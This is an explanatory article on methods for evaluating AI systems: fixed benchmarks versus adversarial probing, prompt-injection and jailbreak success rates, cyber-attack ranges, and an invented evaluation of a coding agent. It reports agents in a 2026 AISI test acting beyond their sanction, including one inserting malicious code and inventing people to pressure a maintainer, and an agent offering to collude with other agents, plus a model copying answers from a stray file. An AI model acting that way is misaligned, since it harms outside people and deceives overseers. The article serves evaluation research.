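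The choice of method can also change which model looks weaker. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models with single messages and whole conversations. Attacks on Amazon's Nova Micro succeeded in 64.9% of single messages and 30.9% of conversations, compared with 34.1% and 88.3% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. Cisco sells security products and so has an interest in alarming results, but these differences are too large to be chance. Some smaller differences could be. If Cisco divided its 1,456 conversations evenly, each model had about 97, and the gap between 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 is within the margin of error.

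### Reporting the effort behind a result

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, includes the number of tries in its hijacking score, which measures how often attackers compromise a model within 15 attacks. According to an iAfrica article based on TechCrunch's reporting, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at 2.3% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

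If all 15 attacks were independent and equally strong, Argon's 2.3% would mean that each attack had about a 0.16% chance of success, and 100 attacks would compromise it about 14% of the time. Real attacks are neither independent nor equally strong, so this is only a rough guide to how much the limit of 15 matters. The score compares models fairly only if the attacks suit each one equally well, and in CAISI's experiment suitability made a difference of 70 points.

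Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which might raise doubts about its independence, but an Nvidia model came last on hijacking.

Evaluators can also report how much a finding cost. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a search for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get past a model's safeguards on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. The search tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model, all built from publicly known techniques. A working jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, where finding one would cost more than $14,200, according to the press release.

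That conclusion is a little too strong. If the failed search cost $14,200, the rule of three gives a 95% lower limit of a third of that, or about $4,700 per finding, which is still 17 times the figure for Gemini. The limit applies only to this kind of search, since someone who invents a new technique might succeed for much less.

### Short tasks and a complete attack

AISI's tests of hacking skill are more informative about ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the institute began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window, moved on to separate hacking challenges, and then built simulated networks. Mythos Preview's 73% success rate comes from the hardest of the separate challenges, each of which tests one skill in isolation.

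The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack, tests whether a model can combine those skills. The agent has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and take data from a protected database. McFadyen and colleagues add that the steps form nine milestones, so an unfinished attempt still earns a partial score. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps.

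The exercise is still strictly a fixed test, because AISI chose the network and the goal beforehand. But the agent chooses its own route, and nobody could have predicted the result from the short tasks. If the attack were 32 independent steps, each with a 73% chance of success and no second try, the agent would finish about once in 24,000 attempts. Finishing 3 times in 10 would require a success rate of about 96% per step. Many of the steps are presumably easier than the expert challenges, and an agent that fails at one can try another way.

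AISI reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement over the earlier checkpoint's 3 of 10 could be chance. With so few attempts, 3 of 10 is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and 6 of 10 with a rate from 26% to 88%. AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, provides better evidence of progress. The earlier checkpoint never finished it, while the later one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

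The long exercise also showed where an attempt failed. In Cooling Tower, the earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Someone who saw only a score of zero might well have concluded that it was.

Neither network had defenders, and the agent started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking tests, yet its release led to no catastrophe. This is a fair reason to doubt that such scores predict harm, but it is weak evidence about ability, because harm also depends on safeguards, defenders and who tries to misuse the model.

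### What realistic testing cost

More realistic tests give agents more opportunity to do real damage. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what happened in July 2026 when the institute compared an existing simulated network with a new one. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. It gave the agents internet access because human attackers have it and the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

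In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and no agent broke out of the sandbox, the closed environment that separates agents from the institute's other systems.

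The institute's mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them not to deceive people or misuse the internet, and the institute noticed only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The figures are a poor estimate of how often this would happen, because most of the actions were part of one connected series by Mythos 5.

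The incident also made the measurement less reliable. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, so the usual margin of error does not apply. If a later run had succeeded, it might have done so partly because of an earlier one.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. By 1 October it had changed its procedures and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It now controls internet access more tightly and monitors evaluations while they run, and it has reviewed how it designs tasks and their environments. The incident report had also included a commitment to check that each task can be solved in the intended way.

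Developers have made similar changes. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic now requires outside testers to use secure sandboxes without internet access, monitor runs continuously and check whether any task is impossible.

These precautions seem justified, but they make some results harder to interpret. An agent without internet access may fail only because it lacks a tool that any attacker could download. Evaluators can reduce this problem by putting copies of common tools and documentation inside the sandbox, and they should list what they included.

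### Choosing a method

The main trade-offs are these:

| | Fixed test | Adversarial probing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High to build, low for each further system | Low to start, but each new system needs a new search |
| Repeatability | Anyone with the items can run them again | Others can replay a finding but not the search |
| Comparability | Good if harnesses and budgets are comparable | Poor unless testers and effort are comparable |
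| Coverage | Even, but limited to what the designers thought of | Patchy, but can uncover surprises |
| Leakage | Gets more likely each time someone uses the items | Low for new inputs, high once findings are public |
| Realism | Often low, especially for short questions | Closer to a determined user or attacker |
| Danger | Low for written questions, higher with tools | Often higher, because testers look for harmful behaviour |

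The danger of testing depends more on what the system can reach than on the method. The Last Ones is a fixed test, but it needs far more precautions than a week of probing a chatbot for arithmetic mistakes.

Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, are expected to use both methods on their most capable models. Signing is voluntary and can help companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories agree to run evaluations suited to each risk, which may include sets of questions, benchmarks and red-teaming. They also agree to do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The evaluations should be valid and reproducible, and testers should try as hard to bring out a model's abilities as realistic misusers would.

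With some exceptions, signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators. Under the Code, these evaluators should get appropriate access to the model, but the Code does not specify what access is appropriate. This is a serious gap, because outside evaluators often get little access, information or time. An evaluator who gets a few days with only the public version of a model could easily miss an ability that a patient attacker would find.

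### An invented evaluation

Suppose an outside evaluator tests an invented coding agent called Wren 3. The report should begin with the exact model version, harness, tools, token limits and dates. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every evaluation should leave such a record, which it calls a "receipt", so that the evaluator can tell which results were affected if someone later finds a fault in the harness. Past runs do sometimes need to be re-examined. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems.

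The evaluator first gives Wren 3 a fixed test of 400 private tasks, with one attempt at each to repair a faulty program. It passes 268, but the logs show that it copied the answer from a stray file in eight of those. Counting the eight as failures leaves 260 passes, or 65%, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. This choice makes little difference, since the score would be 67% if the eight were counted as successes and 66% if they were left out.

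Next comes efficiency. Programmers had already attempted 60 of the tasks, and the evaluator had counted how often each of them ran the program before it worked. The evaluator scores Wren 3 with the squared ratio used in RHAE, but with a maximum of 100%:

| Harness | Tasks solved | Efficiency score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 36 of 60 | 41% | $2.10 | $3.50 |
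| Developer's own | 40 of 60 | 58% | $1.30 | $1.95 |

The efficiency scores include zeros for unsolved tasks, so the overall score of 58% with the developer's harness corresponds to an average of 87% on the 40 solved tasks. If Wren 3 was equally efficient on all 40, it ran the programs about 7% more often than the human baseline.

For the probing, the evaluator asks two questions. The first is whether Wren 3 can find an unreported security flaw in an unfamiliar program. Two specialists spend 40 hours each on this, and an automated tester uses another $3,000 of computing. One specialist sees Wren 3 find a place where the program uses memory it has already given up, a common type of flaw. The specialist had told it which file to inspect, so the evaluator repeats the task without that hint, and Wren 3 finds the flaw in nine of ten fresh runs.

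The second question is whether the system can turn such a flaw into a working attack. It fails all five attempts on each of 30 programs, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, and it stops making further progress well before that limit. The rule of three puts its success rate below 2% if all 150 attempts are independent, but only below about 10% if the five attempts on each program count as one result.

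The report can then state what each result supports:

| Result | Sentence it supports | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| 260 of 400 repairs | "Wren 3 repairs about 65% (60–70%) of tasks like these on its first attempt." | "Wren 3 can do 65% of a programmer's work." |
| Efficiency of 58% | "With its developer's harness, at $1.30 per task, Wren 3 scored 58% for efficiency against programmers." | "Wren 3 is 58% as productive as a programmer." |
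| Flaw found in 9 of 10 runs | "Wren 3 can find at least one serious flaw of this type without help." | "Wren 3 finds 90% of security flaws." |
| No attack in 150 attempts | "Wren 3 built no working attack on 30 programs with 50 million tokens per attempt." | "Wren 3 cannot build attacks." |

The first sentence needs the words "tasks like these" because *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success rate allows predictions only about tasks drawn from the same set. The evaluator should not combine the four results into one grade, because a customer who wants cheap repairs and an official who worries about hacking need different results.

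### Turning a finding into a fixed item

The evaluator may want to know whether other models can find the flaw that Wren 3 found. One program is not enough for a test, so the evaluator plants the same type of flaw in 20 new programs. Skilled people check that each flaw is real and possible to find. The evaluator also makes a repaired copy of each program, since an agent could otherwise score well by reporting a flaw in every program. A grading program checks whether the agent named the right line.

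Suppose Wren 3 finds the flaw in 14 of the 20 programs and wrongly reports a flaw in 3 of the 20 repaired copies. The evaluator can give the same 40 programs to any other model and compare the results. The evaluator should keep the programs private and note that they came from a search on Wren 3. The evaluator chose this type of flaw because Wren 3 had found one, so the test probably favours Wren 3.

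The new test no longer adapts to the system. A different model might miss all 20 flaws and still be excellent at finding another type of flaw that nobody planted. The testers would probably have noticed this in conversation, but the fixed items can't reveal it.

Items also depend on the strength of the model they were developed against. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models, and succeeded at least once against every model. As in the 2025 competition, attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. A fixed test built from attacks on a weak model may therefore make a stronger one look safer than it is.

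Published items can also end up in training data. CAISI released its improved version of AgentDojo, including new hidden tasks such as sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user is due to meet. If later models resist these tasks, their developers may have fixed the underlying weakness or only taught the models to recognise the examples. To find out which, evaluators would have to run another search, with new attacks written for the new model.
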